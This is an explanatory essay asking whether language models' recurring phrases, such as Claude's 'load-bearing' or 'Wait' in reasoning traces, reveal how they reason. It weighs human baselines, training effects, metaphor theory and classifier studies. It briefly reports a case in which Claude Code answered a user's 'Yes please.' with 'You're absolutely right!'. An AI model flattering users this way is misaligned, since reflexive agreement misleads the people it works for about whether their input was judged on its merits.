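# Do the recurring idioms of language models reveal how they reason?

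## What a model idiom is, and what it could be evidence of

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use certain phrases often. Anthropic's Claude often calls an assumption "load-bearing" when other things depend on it, and describes one task as "gated on" another when the first cannot start until the second finishes. Models that write out their working before they answer often begin a sentence with "Wait" and then go back over a step. People who read a lot of this text soon recognise the phrases, and some of them suspect that the phrases reveal how the models reason. Whether they are right depends on what a phrase can be evidence of.

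Claude's phrases are probably the best known, and users call the English that is full of them "Claudish". The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, an interview with the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, traces much of the vocabulary to existing technical fields. For a builder, for example, a load-bearing wall is one that holds up the floor above. Claude's use of such terms is odd because of how often it uses them, how it combines them, and how much it packs into a short statement. Deng built a translator between Claudish and plain English, and *Compile by Training* (2026), which he co-wrote, lists the features it has to handle, including explicit contrasts, metaphors of gates, boundaries and load-bearing structure, and compounds such as "X-shaped" and "X-gated". The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, links the rise of the style to Claude Fable 5, one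 of Anthropic's 2026 models. In its example, a person might write that the data are correct but the format is hard to read, whereas Fable 5 first says that the honest shape of the matter is asymmetric.

### How a model produces a word

A model produces a phrase like "load-bearing" in several steps. Software first splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer recalculates every list, partly by mixing in numbers from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can carry information about the noun "it" refers to. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. These calculations make up the model's internal computation. They depend on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training.

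From the final activation of the last token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting in the software around the model. That software draws one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. Then the calculation runs again for the next token.

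The frequency of a phrase depends partly on temperature, a setting outside the network. Suppose "load", "crucial" and "wrong" are the only tokens with any real chance of following "This assumption is", and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "load" rises to about 87 per cent, so "load-bearing" will turn up more often even though nothing in the network's layers has changed.

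A worse problem for inferring reasoning from wording is that many different calculations could produce the same score for "load". The model might use something like a map of which claims depend on which, or little more than a strong association between "assumption" and "load-bearing" in this sort of document, and the reader would see the same phrase either way.

However, every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. Once "Wait" is in the text, it affects all the later probabilities and may well make a correction more likely. A phrase could therefore affect the answer even if it began as a habit.

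### Two stages of training, and two kinds of text

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous collection of mostly human text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result can continue almost any kind of document in almost any style. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers give it example answers to imitate and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable.

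Pretraining and post-training can both shape a model's phrasing, but post-training has an extra way of producing odd habits. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) point out in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that some kinds of reinforcement learning reward a correct answer in mathematics or code without necessarily rewarding a clear one. In the simplest versions, the reward applies to the whole answer, so a phrase that appears in many successful answers can become more probable whether or not it helped them succeed.

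In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic compares language models to actors or authors that can simulate characters. If that comparison is sound, a verbal habit might belong to the assistant character established in post-training, as a catchphrase belongs to a role, and have little to do with how the network solves a problem.

Many recent models write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before the final answer, which is the part meant for the user. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) gives a good reason not to treat the trace as a direct record of the computation, which is that the same token-by-token process produces both the trace and the answer. Ronacher's example is GPT-OSS, a model whose traces anyone can inspect. It emits a special token to open its working, then ordinary text, then another special token to open the answer, and a separate program sorts the two into different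 streams. Models learn this kind of convention for separating the two, and they sometimes fail to follow it. Ronacher describes older models that, with reasoning switched off, wrote their working into a command-line tool instead.

Companies usually hide the reasoning traces of their closed models, and Ronacher presumes that a simpler model redacts and summarises them for display. If so, a phrase in the "thinking" that a user sees may come from the summariser.

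The difference between trace and answer matters especially for "Wait". *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a commenter on the Chinese site Zhihu who noticed a preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model repeating "oh wait" while coding. The commenter did not say whether the words appeared in the trace or the answer. In a trace, "oh wait" might accompany a real correction, but in a finished answer it would more likely be a leftover or an imitation of spontaneity. A count that mixes the two would be hard to interpret.

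### What counts as a model idiom

A model idiom is a word, phrase, metaphor or sentence pattern that a model uses much more often than comparable human writers do. Frequency is the only criterion, so the meaning of a model idiom can be obvious from its words. Anyone who knows what a load-bearing wall is can work out what a load-bearing assumption is. An ordinary idiom such as "kick the bucket" has to be learned whole, because its meaning, to die, does not follow from "kick" and "bucket". *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) studies how well models understand ordinary idioms. An expression can be an idiom in both senses, as "smoking gun" would be if a model used it far more than people do.

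Frequency alone does not make an expression a model idiom, because technical terms have to recur. A structural survey of an old house will use "load-bearing" often, whoever writes it. Wu and colleagues make this point when they define a narrower notion, the verbal tic, as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) retells a case that fits their definition well. In July 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked a user whether it should delete a piece of code. The user typed "Yes please." and Claude Code replied, "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim that could be right or wrong.

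Wu and colleagues propose two measurements that separate how often a pattern occurs from whether it is needed. The first is the share of responses that contain the pattern. The second is the share that contain it and in which human judges find at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. If "load-bearing" appears in 40 of 100 replies and the judges object to it in 25, the figures are 0.40 and 0.25. The definition of a model idiom requires only the first measurement, taken for both models and people.

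Most of the difficulty is in that second figure, the human baseline, because the human text has to resemble the model's text in genre and purpose. Clark and colleagues compare chat with film subtitles, coding sessions with posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and essays with student essays on the same assignments. The essays are the closest match. Answering strangers' programming questions is a different task from reporting on one's own changes to a repository, so a gap between the coding sessions and the StackExchange posts could partly reflect the task rather than the writer. The marketing research agency Graphite, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, matches by topic, comparing 10,000 articles by Claude Opus 5.5 with 10,000 human ones. It counts a feature as a sign of AI when it is at least twice as frequent in the model's articles. That threshold is a judgment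 call, because nobody has a principled value for "much more often".

Clark and colleagues use a second comparison, which needs no human writers. They translate each sentence of a model's output into Japanese and back into English with a translation program. The meaning should survive, so if a construction becomes rarer, the model could have said the same thing another way. This helps to separate a text's surface style from what it says. But machine translation tends to make any distinctive prose more ordinary, including prose written by people, so the method cannot establish a model idiom without a human comparison.

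Human baselines are also changing as people pick up idioms from models. Deng told the University of Waterloo that he now catches himself describing things as "byte-identical" or "[something]-gated". Mint's *Now we’re all starting to talk like AI chatbots too* describes a San Francisco start-up whose staff get a mark on a whiteboard each time they say "load-bearing" or "genuinely". A baseline from 2026 will contain some of this borrowed speech and will make the model look more ordinary than it is. A baseline from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoids this problem but misses topics people have started to write about since.

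Some of the words on a user's screen do not come from the model. Jadhav notes that a person wrote the whimsical verbs that Claude Code displays while it is busy, and a setting can change them. There is also hardly any human baseline for "Wait" in a reasoning trace, since people seldom write down their thinking as they go. Transcripts of people solving problems aloud are perhaps the closest equivalent. Without such a baseline, calling "Wait" a model idiom is a reasonable guess based on a comparison with edited prose, in which writers have already deleted their false starts.

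### Three claims

If a phrase passes these tests for a model idiom, an observer might make any of three claims about it, each stronger than the last.

The **authorship claim** is that a reader can tell from the idiom which model wrote a text. Proving it would require giving a judge texts whose authors only the experimenter knows, written by several models and humans on the same subjects, and counting wrong attributions as well as correct ones. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) is about a demanding version of this task, where a model must identify a human or AI author from a single text.

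Suppose Claude writes one in ten of a company's memos, and "load-bearing" occurs in 20 per cent of Claude's memos but 1 per cent of everyone else's. The odds that Claude wrote a memo containing the phrase are then 1 to 9 multiplied by 20, which gives a probability of about 69 per cent. The phrase is a useful clue, but attributing every memo that contains it to Claude would be wrong nearly a third of the time. Combining many phrases can give better results. None of this requires a theory of why Claude uses them.

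The **training claim** is that the idiom is evidence of how developers trained the model. Proving it requires connecting the phrase to a particular cause. Training records might do this if they showed that the phrase was common in the example answers or that graders favoured answers containing it. An experiment might also do it by training two copies of a model in ways that differ in only one respect. Clark and colleagues use this kind of intervention when they train a model under a penalty for length and measure how its choice of constructions shifts. Pressure to save tokens might likewise lead a model to prefer "gated on", because it is shorter than "cannot start until".

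Weaker evidence is common and easy to overrate. Jadhav observes that Claude Code's verbal tics tend to disappear with the next model release, which suggests that they come from training. We can't tell from this which part of training produces them, because the data, the example answers and the rewards may all change between releases. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) wonders whether Claude's voice grew out of millions of small human preferences for one sentence over another, but doubts it, reasoning that centuries of writers competing for readers did not push prose in that direction. Both the guess and the doubt are plausible, and only records or experiments could settle the matter.

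The **computation claim** is that the idiom reveals how the model arrives at its answers. People who find the phrases revealing usually have this claim in mind, and it includes the argument that recurring metaphors reflect how a model organises a problem. Counting phrases cannot prove it. Someone would have to find a pattern in the activations that occurs with the phrase, show that the pattern carries out the process the phrase describes, and show that altering the pattern changes the answer accordingly.

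Suppose a model reviews an argument and calls its third premise load-bearing. If the phrase reflects how the model reached its verdict, then weakening the model's internal representation of that premise should change the verdict more than weakening its representation of the others. If the verdict stays the same, the phrase doesn't describe the model's computation, though it may still describe the argument correctly. A similar test for "Wait" would check whether the model then recomputes the earlier step or continues to a conclusion that was already settled.

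One of the three claims can be true of a text while another is false. Developers sometimes train one model on the output of another, a practice known as distillation, and cmart maintains that models trained on even a little of Claude's output, including Kimi K3, have picked up its voice. If so, a reader who sees "load-bearing" in Kimi K3's output would be wrong to name Claude as the author but right to infer that Claude's text played some part in the training. Kimi K3 may not produce the phrase by the same calculation as Claude, because it is a different network with different weights.

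## The argument that recurring metaphors reflect how a model organises a problem

One Claude user has made a fairly detailed case for the computation claim. It starts from Claude Fable 5's habit of describing files, disks and test suites as if they acted like people. In this user's conversations, the model has written that a prompt "will lag the disk", that the disk "will not lie to you", and that a test suite "vouches for" the code it has run. It has also described some requests as "tasks wearing a question's clothes".

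Ordinary English also describes things as if they act, as in "five dollars will buy a ticket", "the wind slammed the door" and, in academic writing, "the paper argues". The user thinks that Claude does this much more, and systematically, and that the pattern may reflect how the model organises a complicated problem.

### From a relation to a role

One of the user's examples is "The files argue back, the talk doesn't," translated as "written files can contradict an ongoing discussion." Suppose someone tells Claude that a server listens on port 3000, but a configuration file gives the port as 8080. The file is evidence against the statement, and nothing has to happen for that relation to hold. It can be written as R(a, b), where a is the file, b is the statement and R means "is evidence against".

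Claude's phrase turns the relation into an action, so that a "argues with" b. The file then needs a role that suits the relation. Evidence against a claim resembles one side of a dispute, so the phrase casts the file as a disputer. The user describes this step as a mapping from relations to roles. The same relation can supply other roles. A test suite that "vouches for" something is cast as a witness, and a disk that "doesn't lie" is cast as an informant.

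Claude gives each object only the few human abilities that its role requires. In Claude's description, the file can dispute a claim, but it has no plans and no opinion of the person it contradicts. The user therefore calls such objects partial actors. Over a long project, Claude comes to describe many parts of the software this way, as witnesses and informants.

The plain translation leaves out half of the example. "The talk doesn't" might mean that nothing in a conversation will expose a false statement, or that people talking tend to go along with each other. The reader has to guess which, and that makes the next step in the argument harder to follow.

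### Compression and capability

The user next observes that these metaphors are much shorter than their plain translations, and suggests that a model with many relations to keep track of would benefit from a short way to express them.

If Claude reasons about a problem through a metaphor, its conclusions should match those that follow from the actual relations in the problem. But the metaphor brings in extra material. Describing files as being in a dispute, for example, suggests motives and tempers that files don't have. The reasoner has to use the parts of the metaphor that fit and ignore the rest. This is easy to do once. The user proposes that doing it repeatedly through a long project, without losing track of the underlying relations, takes a capable reasoner, and that Fable 5 may manage it where a human reader gets lost.

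The user's wordy translations make the evidence for compression look stronger than it is. "The prompt will lag the disk, the disk will not lie to you" has 13 words and its translation has 29, but "The prompt may be out of date; trust the disk" gives the same advice in 10. Another example recommends instruments that "would rather die than guess" and suggests thanking them when they do. That sentence and its translation both have 14 words, and "Build tools that fail fast, and welcome their failures" gives the same advice in nine.

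Some of the phrases are hard to shorten. "The run day speaks first" apparently means that running a certain task takes priority over everything else on the list. It is brief partly because it leaves out which task and which list, and only someone who has followed the project can fill these in. Shorthand commonly omits such details, and doing so doesn't require a metaphor.

There is also no evidence yet that Claude keeps the relations intact. A model that writes "the disk will not lie to you" and then handles the disk correctly for the next hour may have reasoned successfully from the metaphor. It could also have relied on the earlier, plainer text about the disk, which is usually still in the conversation and available at every step. Or it could have represented the situation accurately without metaphor all along, and used figurative words only when it wrote.

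A better test would use a case where relying on the metaphor and relying on the facts lead to different behaviour. In the disk example, the plain meaning is only that the disk is more up to date than the prompt, while an informant who never lies is a stronger guarantee. If the file on the disk were recent but corrupted, a model relying on the honest informant metaphor should trust the file more, and so make more mistakes, than a model relying only on the disk being more recent. Such mistakes would be much better evidence of metaphorical reasoning than the success cited in the user's argument.

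### What the examples establish

The argument relies on an assumed connection between wording and reasoning. The user says that if Claude organises complex problems as animated relations between things, this language would give it a convenient vocabulary. That seems right as a conditional, but the argument was supposed to help find out whether Claude does organise problems in this way.

The user provides seven phrases, all from one person's conversations with one model and chosen because they illustrate the idea well. The user does not count how often Fable 5 writes like this, compare it with human programmers, or measure anything inside the network. A reader asked whether the user had tried to quantify the habit across several versions of Claude. Counting how often inanimate subjects take verbs normally used for people could establish that the habit is a model idiom, but not what produces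 it.

Programmers' English was full of partial actors long before language models existed. Programmers say that servers listen and refuse connections, that two computers shake hands, that processes have parents and children, and that an administrator can kill a process. A model that learned from a lot of their writing would pick up the pattern along with the vocabulary, and could extend it to new objects. "A suite that has bitten you" is probably not a stock phrase, so Claude isn't merely repeating what it has read. But language models produce new examples of almost every pattern in their training text, including rhyme schemes and the layout of legal contracts.

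### Other explanations

One reader of the argument suggested that these metaphors might be common in language models because the models are themselves inanimate things that behave in partly animate ways. The metaphors would then be a sort of projection. This explanation requires the model to represent itself as half-animate and then to extend that to disks and test suites, and there is no evidence for either step.

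The same reader said that ChatGPT also does this, and that its talk of gremlins is another way of making inanimate things partly alive. If creature metaphors and talking files are versions of one habit, the habit isn't unique to Fable 5 and is harder to treat as a sign of that model's unusual ability.

A second proposal links models' shorthand to the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. Models increasingly specialise in finishing a task within a single window, so their shorthand has to work only until the task is done and can be useless a month later. A mathematician who expects a problem to take years needs ideas and notation that will still make sense after sleep and distraction, and that other people can understand. On this view, a Claudish phrase and an elegant new piece of theory serve similar purposes and differ mostly in how long they have to last.

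This proposal explains the obscurity of Claudish rather well. It does much less to explain why the shorthand consists of disputers and witnesses, since abbreviations would also work. The reader who proposed it openly assumed that the model writes this way because it is useful, and compared this to the common assumption that animals evolve traits because the traits help them. Biologists have learned to be careful with that assumption. Blood is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, and the redness needn't have any use. Similarly, a phrase can accompany successful answers without contributing to them.

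Pressure towards short answers is another possible explanation, and the length-penalty experiment by Clark and colleagues is relevant to it. Another Claude user reports that the style gets thicker the longer Claude works alone, whether through extended reasoning or repeated tool use. That would fit the context-window proposal, since a model working alone isn't writing for a reader. It would fit equally well if a few early metaphors simply made later ones more likely.

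These explanations are compatible with each other and with the user's. They matter because they all predict that Claude will write sentences like "the files argue back" even if nothing in its computation resembles someone arguing.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists and linguists have argued since about 1980 over a very similar inference about humans. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson began the argument with their conceptual metaphor theory. People talk of attacking a position, defending it, and winning or losing a debate. According to the theory, these expressions belong together because speakers understand argument partly in terms of war. Lakoff (1993) makes the general claim that the regularities behind metaphorical expressions are mappings in thought from one area of experience to another, and that the words follow from these mappings.

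If that is right for people, an observer can learn about how a person thinks by collecting their metaphors. The same reasoning is applied to Claude, except that the metaphors describe evidence in terms of human disputes instead of argument in terms of war.

The strength of the theory's claim depends on what "understand in terms of" means. Murphy (1996), in *On metaphoric representation*, separates two interpretations, using the metaphor of love as a journey. In the strong version, people have no detailed concept of love itself and understand it through their concept of a journey. In the weak version, they have a separate concept of love, but the metaphor has influenced its content.

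Applied to Claude, the strong version would mean that the model has no separate representation of evidence and uses its representation of quarrels to handle a conflict between a file and a statement. This is hard to believe, because quarrels have features that evidence lacks, such as grudges and interruptions, and a model that applied these to configuration files would presumably make some very strange mistakes. The weak version, that Claude represents evidence separately but the representation has picked up some features of disputes, is more plausible. A third possibility is that evidence and disputes simply resemble each other, since in both one thing counts against another. That would be enough to make "argue" a good word for what the file does, even if the metaphor had no effect on the underlying concept. Murphy favours this kind of account for people, based on structural similarity.

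Murphy's most important objection is that the reasoning is circular. A researcher notices that people use the language of war when they talk about arguments, and infers that people think of arguments as wars. Asked for evidence, the researcher points to the same language. But that language is what the inference was meant to explain, so it can't also be independent evidence for it. More expressions of the same kind don't help, because each one raises the same question. The researcher needs evidence other than the way people talk, such as how quickly they understand a sentence or what they decide to do.

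The idea that Claude organises problems around actors comes from the seven Claudish phrases, and so far those phrases are the only evidence for it.

Murphy's second objection is that people use many metaphors for one thing. They speak of love as a journey, but also as madness, a physical force or a patient in poor health. If each metaphor shaped the concept, the concept would be incoherent. Claude mixes metaphors within a single sentence, describing a test suite as a witness that vouches for the code and then as an animal with teeth that has bitten someone. Both images fit tests, which provide evidence and can catch bugs. It is difficult to see how one representation could be organised as both a witness and a dog, but a writer with an ordinary understanding of tests could easily use both images.

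McGlone (2007) objects to how communication researchers had been inferring people's attitudes and beliefs from the figurative expressions they use to describe personal experience, a practice closer still to the case of Claude. McGlone complains that the researchers rarely examined the theory this depended on, although other disciplines had seriously challenged it.

The theory also has defenders, including Gibbs (2011), who reviews psychological and linguistic evidence in *Evaluating Conceptual Metaphor Theory* and answers several of the critics. As he describes the theory, most metaphorical language arises from patterns of metaphorical thought that a speaker already has. Both sides appeal to experiments, which suggests that collections of phrases were no longer settling the dispute.

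### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

The best-known experiments are in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, Addison, and asked them to propose solutions. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, made up 74 per cent of the proposals from students who read about a beast and 56 per cent from those who read about a virus. More of the students who read about a virus wanted to deal with causes such as poverty and poor schools.

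The effect remained when the reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus". It disappeared when participants gave a synonym for one of those words and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word alone wasn't enough to produce it. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the report's last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor gives readers a framework into which they fit the information that follows.

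Hardly any of the students noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, 3 per cent picked the metaphor and the great majority picked the statistics. The same pair reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that the metaphor also affected which policies people chose from a list.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, criticised the design because it had no neutral version, so it couldn't show which of the two metaphors was having an effect. They also objected that the rest of the report was full of phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could extend either metaphor. They added a version that called crime a "problem", wrote a second report without the supporting phrases, and in two of their four experiments asked for people's preferences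 both before and after reading.

Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect. Each participant's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of their top two policies that involved enforcement. The averages were 1.05 when the report called crime a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a problem. In the experiments that measured preferences beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

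Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Much of the reply concerns neighbourhood watch schemes, which both teams had classed as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated the schemes at about 59 in 2011 but only about 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the schemes as reform and combined data from the largest of Steen and colleagues' experiments with a new sample of their own. In the combined data, 34.0 per cent of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 per cent of the virus group. Under the old classification, the same data had shown an effect in the opposite direction.

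A result that changes direction with the classification of one answer is not very reassuring, even if the new classification is better. Their further experiment is more persuasive because it left out the neighbourhood schemes. In it, 521 people had to choose between more street patrols and education reform. In the beast group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent in the virus group. The difference is about 8 percentage points, less than half the original 18, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). They also doubted that "problem" is a fair neutral control, since replacing a metaphor with it changes how vivid and severe the sentence sounds.

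Together, these studies make it plausible that a single metaphor sometimes shifts people's choices a little. But they measured how readers respond to a metaphor someone else wrote. None tested whether a person who spontaneously calls crime a beast already thinks of it that way. The argument about Claude depends on this inference from language to thought, which Murphy criticised.

A model reads its own output, so "the disk will not lie to you" could influence Claude's later decisions in the way that "beast" may have influenced the students. An experimenter could stop Claude halfway through a project, replace the metaphors in its notes with plain statements, and let it continue from both versions. This would matter most where the software has replaced a long conversation with a summary, because a metaphor in the summary might then be the only information the model had. If the two versions led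 to different decisions, the wording would have influenced them, though the metaphor could still have started as a habit of style.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Even if Lakoff is right about people, it doesn't follow that he is right about language models. His theory depends on a difference between concrete and abstract experience. People move through space and struggle against other bodies from infancy, and in his theory they use that experience to understand abstract things like love and argument. A model that has learned mostly from text has no such starting point. It learned about both quarrels and configuration files through words, and it has probably seen far more configuration files than any human ever will. There is no obvious reason why it would need to draw on quarrels to understand configuration files.

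Models also acquire their wording differently from people. Parents and teachers correct how children talk, but reinforcement learning directly adjusts a model's weights according to scores for its replies. A model's style can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with how it solves problems, which makes it riskier to infer its reasoning from its style.

In its post on the characters that models simulate, Anthropic writes that the networks are very different from human brains and that their training is quite unlike either evolution or human learning. Yet it finds that assistants such as Claude behave in strikingly human ways. For example, they often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task. Such behaviour is a poor guide to the mechanism behind it, because a network trained to continue human writing would produce human-sounding metaphors whether it had learned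 human ways of thinking or only the patterns of human sentences.

Murphy's circularity problem is hard to avoid when studying people, because nobody can look inside a speaker for the concept of war. But if a model's weights are available, a researcher can record every activation, change one, and run the same input again, so there is less excuse for relying on phrases alone.

### How much the phrases should change anyone's mind

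Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. Let C be the claim that Claude organises problems around partial actors and that this affects its answers. Let E be the evidence, which is that Claude often writes phrases like "the files argue back". Then

P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / [P(E | C) P(C) + P(E | not C) P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the probability someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is the probability they should give it afterwards. P(E | C) is how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and P(E | not C) is how likely it would be if the claim were false.

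All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that someone starts with a probability of 0.3. If the claim is true, they strongly expect such phrases, and put their probability at 0.9. If it is false, they still expect them, because of programmers' jargon, training and the pull of Claude's own earlier words, so they put it at 0.8. The result is

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) ≈ 0.33

The phrases raise the probability of the claim only from 0.30 to 0.33. They are very likely to appear if the claim is true, but almost as likely if it is false, and the size of the increase depends on the ratio of those two likelihoods.

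Anyone who finds the metaphors stronger evidence than this will probably disagree with the 0.8, the chance of seeing such phrases if the claim is false. If the other explanations were poor and that chance were only 0.3, the same calculation would put the claim's probability at about 0.56. The disagreement is more about how well ordinary training explains Claude's phrases than about how apt the metaphors are.

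After the first one or two examples, the other phrases add almost no evidence, because all seven come from one model and were selected by one person. If a general habit of style produced the first, it very likely produced the other six. Seven independent phrases, each with the same likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, would together raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.49, but these phrases are not independent and should raise it by much less.

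Compare a test whose result would be surprising if the claim were false. A researcher might look for an activation pattern that occurs when Claude describes a file as a disputer, and check whether the same pattern is at work when Claude resolves a conflict between a file and a user in completely plain language. They would then alter the pattern and see whether Claude trusts a different source. Suppose that this would succeed with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. From the same starting point of 0.3, success gives

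0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) ≈ 0.77

Failure would also be informative, lowering the probability to about 0.09. The phrases alone couldn't provide such evidence, because hardly any sentence Claude might write would count against the claim.

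## Counts of recurring phrases in model output

Counting expressions across thousands of texts gives a better sample of how a model writes than picking seven phrases by hand. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of model text and 870 times in a human one. If the collections are the same size, the models use the phrase 3.2 times as often as people do. It has as good a claim to be a model idiom as "load-bearing", though probably no one would take it as evidence of how models reason. Many of the phrases found in these larger counts are just as ordinary.

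### Telling models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a text. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained the classifier, a separate neural network, on 10,000 responses from each model. It identified the correct model for 97.1 per cent of the remaining responses, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

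All five models date from 2024, but newer work has found a similar pattern. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in imitation of particular people. When the researchers plotted the reviews by style, each model's reviews still formed their own cluster.

Sun and colleagues then removed parts of the text to find out what the classifier relied on. Without punctuation and formatting, accuracy was 95.1 per cent. When they also shuffled the words of each response, it was still 88.9 per cent. Shuffling the letters reduced it to 39.1 per cent. So the classifier relied mostly on which words a model uses and how often, and word order added little.

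A much simpler program, which used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs, reached 85.5 per cent. The most useful expressions for ChatGPT included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and those for Claude included "here", "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less than the other models did. These are mostly connecting words, and none resembles the metaphors that people find revealing.

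A classifier can often still identify which model wrote a response after the response has been rewritten. Sun and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, paraphrase every response, translate it into Chinese or summarise it in a paragraph, and trained a new classifier on each set. Accuracy was 91.4 per cent for the paraphrases, 91.8 per cent for the translations and 58.1 per cent for the summaries. They conclude that the models' responses differ in meaning as well as in wording.

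The paraphrases and translations only partly support that conclusion, because a translator will usually keep a response's length, the order of its points and perhaps its layout, and "certainly" has an obvious Chinese equivalent. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with "xxx" and kept only the formatting marks, a classifier still identified the right model 73.1 per cent of the time. Length and layout explain the results for summaries less well, because a one-paragraph summary loses most of both. Those results suggest that the models differ in what they include. When Sun and colleagues asked a model to describe the differences, it characterised ChatGPT's answers as detailed and full of background, and Claude's as limited to the main points.

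### Why recognising the author is not enough

The result for summaries doesn't support the computation claim, even though choosing what to include is closer to reasoning than choosing between "overall" and "here". A hospital secretary may know which of two doctors dictated a letter because one explains the condition at length and the other only lists the medication. The letters would be equally easy to tell apart whether the doctors reached their diagnoses in the same way or in different ways.

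The classifier can identify a model by its wording without any information about how the model reasons. Sun and colleagues trained it on texts labeled with the names of the models that wrote them, so it could use any difference that predicted the name. Given only the first token of a response, it was right about half the time. To learn about reasoning from wording, a researcher would have to check whether differences in two models' wording correspond to differences in how they solve problems. Sun and colleagues did not measure how the models solved problems.

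An article in Scientific American discusses several possible reasons why models might have idiolects, a term linguists use for a person's own variety of language. A model may simply keep using words it picked up in training, or it may prime itself, so that using a word once makes it more likely to use that word again. The article also suggests that idiolects may reflect emergent abilities, which are skills nobody trained the model to have. Only this last explanation connects wording with ability, and high classification accuracy doesn't favor it over the other two.

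Sun and colleagues have more direct evidence about where a fingerprint comes from. They took the base versions (pretrained only) of two models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and trained both on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Conversely, when they trained one copy of a third model, Qwen2.5 7B, on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

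Two different networks became hard to tell apart after training on the same text, while training on different text made it easy to distinguish two copies of one network. The wording depended much more on the training text than on the network. This is good evidence for the training claim but discouraging for the computation claim, because Llama and Gemma still had different numbers of layers and different weights when their prose had become nearly indistinguishable. Sun and colleagues examined only the text, so the experiment can't rule out that training on the same dialogues also made the two networks work more alike, and a reader couldn't have told from the prose alone whether it had.

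Shared training text also complicates the authorship claim. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any of Grok's responses, and when they tested it on those responses, it labelled 82.8 per cent of them as ChatGPT's. This shows that such a classifier can consistently attribute text to the wrong model. It doesn't prove that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's output, because the classifier could only choose among the models it was trained on.

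### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer questions and carry out requests. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured how far it moves a model's writing from human prose. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including podcasts, news, fiction and academic papers. They gave the first passage to a model, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. The human baseline therefore has the same author, topic and genre as the prompt.

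One study compared human writing with text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3. It counted 66 features of grammar and style listed by the linguist Douglas Biber. The base models used these features at rates fairly close to those in human writing, but the tuned models did not. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nouns made from verbs and adjectives, such as "development", about twice as often as people did. The word "tapestry" occurred at 155 times the human rate and appeared in 23 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs.

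Llama 3 70B has almost nine times as many weights as Llama 3 8B and does better on standard tests, but the two differ from human style in much the same ways. When a classifier tried to sort all the texts by source, most of its mistakes were mixing up two sizes of the same model. If these stylistic features came from a way of reasoning that improves with capability, the larger model should presumably have used them differently.

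Some raw counts are misleading, as Reinhart and colleagues point out. Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, mainly because it got stuck in one text and repeated the name 308 times. The tuned Llama models overused "continuation" because they sometimes began their response to the request with "Here is the continuation of the text". Counting how many texts contain a word, as well as how often it occurs, helps identify the first problem but not the second.

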